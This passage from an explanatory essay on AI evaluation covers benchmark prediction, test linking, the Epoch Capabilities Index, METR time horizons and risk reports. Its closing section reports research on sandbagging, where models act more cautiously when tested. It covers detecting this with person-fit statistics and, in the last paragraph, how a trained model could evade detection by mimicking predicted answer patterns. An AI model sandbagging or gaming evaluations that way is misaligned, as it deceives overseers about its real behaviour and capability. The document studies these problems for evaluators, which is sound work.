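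Bad predictions make this estimate noisier but don't bias it. For stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though by an average of only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. Even in the easier setting, a random sample twice as large did better than every other method.

The harder setting tests an unusually large gap, because a new release is usually closer to its predecessors than the top 30% of models are to the bottom half. Li and colleagues found a smaller loss in a milder test that calibrated on older releases and predicted newer ones. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test adaptive selection or focus on safety. But both studies that shortened safety benchmarks with IRT used random splits, which make prediction easier, so the same reduction in questions may not work for the next frontier model.

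Later work has made prediction more flexible. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does not require the older models to have all answered the same items, which would suit a pool that keeps changing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores on 133 benchmarks and estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much several predictors disagree. An evaluator could run the full test whenever the predictors disagree, but predictors that learned from the same older models may agree and still be wrong about a stronger one.

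Another approach tries to remove the effect of unequal preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same benchmark-specific training before testing it. This suits a capability test, which is meant to show what a model could do, but on a behaviour test the extra training would change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

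### Linking an old test to a new one

Exam boards keep scales comparable by including some old questions, called anchor items, in each new test. Suppose a safety evaluator does the same with five anchor items whose average difficulty is 0.4 on the old scale. The evaluator calibrates the new test on newer, safer models and sets their average ability to 0, which gives the same five items an average difficulty of −0.6 on the new scale. If both scales use the same unit, adding 1.0 to each ability estimate from the new test converts it to the old scale.

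Suppose developers have trained on one of the five anchors, which makes it two units easier for the new models. The anchors' average difficulty on the new scale falls to −1.0, so the evaluator adds 1.4 instead of 1.0, and every new model looks 0.4 units safer than it is. Taking the median of the five item-by-item shifts (1, 1, 1, 1 and 3) gives the correct 1.0, but this method works only if most of the anchors are sound.

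Some of the new models also have to fail each anchor prompt. An old prompt that every new model passes has no finite difficulty on the new scale, so it can't link that scale to the old one. A developer therefore has to introduce the harder prompts before the old ones saturate.

Unlike exam boards, which can't bring back the students of ten years ago, AI evaluators can give new items to old models, provided the models are still available and haven't changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their retest of 16 hosted models to develop a check for such changes. They matched each model to the stored answers it most resembled on 500 items, which correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models.

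Comparing individual answers distinguishes models better than comparing abilities. With 40 items, ability estimates could separate 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The models in the other 41 pairs had matching abilities but still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items.

One hosted model's results changed on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items over two months. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues concluded that the model served under that name had changed, because their resampling predicted a difference of only 2.0%. The case is less clear than these figures suggest, because a typical model's results changed on 25% of the benchmark's items when they asked the same questions again.

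### The Epoch Capabilities Index near the top

The research group Epoch AI links whole benchmarks through the models they have in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It treats each benchmark as one large item on the two-parameter curve, with its own difficulty and slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores don't matter much as long as enough models have been tested on both easy and hard benchmarks.

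The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* now fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls it "saturation-proof", though this depends on a steady supply of harder benchmarks. A model's expected score on the ARC-AGI benchmark rises from 20% to 80% with a gain of about 13 ECI points, and the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year. On WeirdML, where scores rise more gradually with capability, the same increase takes about 35 points, so at that rate the benchmark should last two and a half years.

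A benchmark near its ceiling gives a much vaguer reading of capability. In the toy model of *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, puts a model's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. (The post warns that its assumptions are too simple near the ends of the curve.)

New benchmarks have the opposite problem. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The first model to do well on such a benchmark may get too much credit until others catch up. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's ECI can shift when new data arrive, even if its own scores haven't changed.

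In Epoch AI's table of index scores for models released up to early August 2026, four leading models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) were within 1.4 points of one another, but each had a 90% interval about six points wide. The interval for o3, released in April 2025, was about three points wide. Saturation probably explains only part of the difference in width, because the intervals measure a model's position relative to the two fixed models and so also widen with distance from them. The leaders share that source of error, so the index may separate them a little better than their overlapping intervals suggest, but it doesn't give them a clear order.

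*Frontier Lag* (2026) checked the index against a measure outside the pool of benchmarks, the ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. The correlation was 0.93 across 53 models. This supports the scale over a wide range of models, but it is little evidence of how two models a point apart compare.

The index also can't correct for one developer's preparation. Claude models scored higher than the fitted curves predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence of specialisation. If a developer specialises in the kinds of task most benchmarks use, a single scale will overstate its models' general capability.

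### Difficulty in hours of human work

METR bases task difficulty on human completion times instead of model results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. New models don't change how long the tasks take people, so the difficulties stay fixed. METR's scale agrees fairly well with that of Ho and colleagues, who found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

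However, a fixed difficulty doesn't protect the test from targeted training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the suite had only six two-to-four-hour tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained on such contests could raise its model's time horizon without improving at long tasks in general.

METR's suite is also running out of hard tasks, and METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reported that in March 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at the long end.

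With so few failures left, the results depend more on how METR analyses the data. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. Adding tasks also has a drawback. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its January update to the suite slightly altered the quantity it was estimating.

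High reliability is even harder to measure. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99 times in 100, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, since a model that passes 300 tasks without a failure has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If each task took 16 hours, one expert attempt at all 300 would take 600 eight-hour working days. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, because if faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

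Both scales measure capability. Behaviour tests have no natural equivalent of working time, although the hours or dollars an attacker needs to break a model come close.

### What risk reports rely on

Anthropic used an internal version of ECI in its release assessment of Claude Mythos Preview and included the results in the model's April system card (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, this version covered about 300 models, and most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty. The summary reports that the capability trend had become between 1.86 and 4.28 times as steep, depending on where the analysis placed the change. The index therefore supported the view that progress had sped up, but it left unclear whether the acceleration was moderate or dramatic.

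Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied far less on measurement. As with the release of Opus 4.6, the tests were saturated, so the main evidence on automated research was a staff survey, which covered only 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its summary of that review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluation results.

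In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI assistance had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low, though "with noticeably less conviction", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

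### Models that behave differently when tested

The February risk report also considered whether sandbagging could distort estimates of what the models can do. Sandbagging usually means performing badly on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability. On a behaviour test, the equivalent is acting more safely than usual. This is a practical concern because models can often tell conventional tests from real use.

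Item response theory offers a partial check, because it predicts the pattern of a model's answers as well as their number. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable the pattern is at the model's estimated ability. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, called l_z, compares l, the log-likelihood of all the model's answers, with the value expected at that ability:

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / standard deviation of l

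An example test has five easy items that a model should pass 90% of the time and five hard ones that it should pass 10% of the time. A model that passes every easy item and fails every hard one gets an l_z of 1.05. Another model fails three easy items but passes three hard ones. It has the same score of five out of ten and, if the items discriminate equally, the same estimated ability, but its l_z is −5.3.

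To test the method, the researchers gave models a system prompt that announced an evaluation and told them to be as cautious as possible. Some runs applied this instruction to every item (uniform sandbagging). Others applied it selectively, either only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The instruction had three framings: plain, with a persona, and with an incentive. The auditor flagged a run if its l_z was as low as those of the lowest tenth of 171 ordinary models. The table shows how many runs the statistic flagged.

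| Where the model was extra cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| After a trigger phrase only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Detection was 80% to 100% for selective sandbagging but only 18% to 20% for uniform sandbagging under two of the three framings. A model that becomes more cautious on everything produces nearly the same pattern as a model that is safer. The samples are also small, and ten detections in ten runs are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

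To catch uniform sandbagging, the auditor can compare a model's ability on a 40-item test with its past ability. Uniform sandbagging raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, while selective sandbagging raised it by about 0.3. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and using both checks raised detection to 94–97% for every kind of sandbagging.

False alarms limit what an auditor can conclude from a flag. By design, the person-fit check flags 10% of honest models, and adding a second check can only increase that share. If 10 of 1,000 models were sandbagging selectively, the person-fit check alone would flag about 9 of them along with 99 honest ones. Training on a few leaked hard items can also trigger a flag without any sandbagging, because it produces the same pattern of passing hard items and failing easier ones.

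Comparing a model with its own past ability doesn't work for a newly released model, which has no earlier results. An auditor could compare it with its predecessor, but a real improvement in safety would look the same as uniform sandbagging. If the model was already sandbagging when the auditor first measured it, the baseline would be wrong too.

Neither check works well at the ceiling. A model that passes every item has no surprising failures for a person-fit statistic to detect. If its past record was also perfect, its estimated ability won't change either, however differently it behaves in real use.

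Above all, these models were following an instruction to be cautious and had not been trained to avoid detection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that their experiments don't show the methods would catch a model trained to do so. Such a model could learn the published item properties, choose an ability level slightly above its own, and pass each item with the probability that the curve predicts at that level. Its l_z would then look normal, and a 40-item test couldn't detect a small enough rise in ability.
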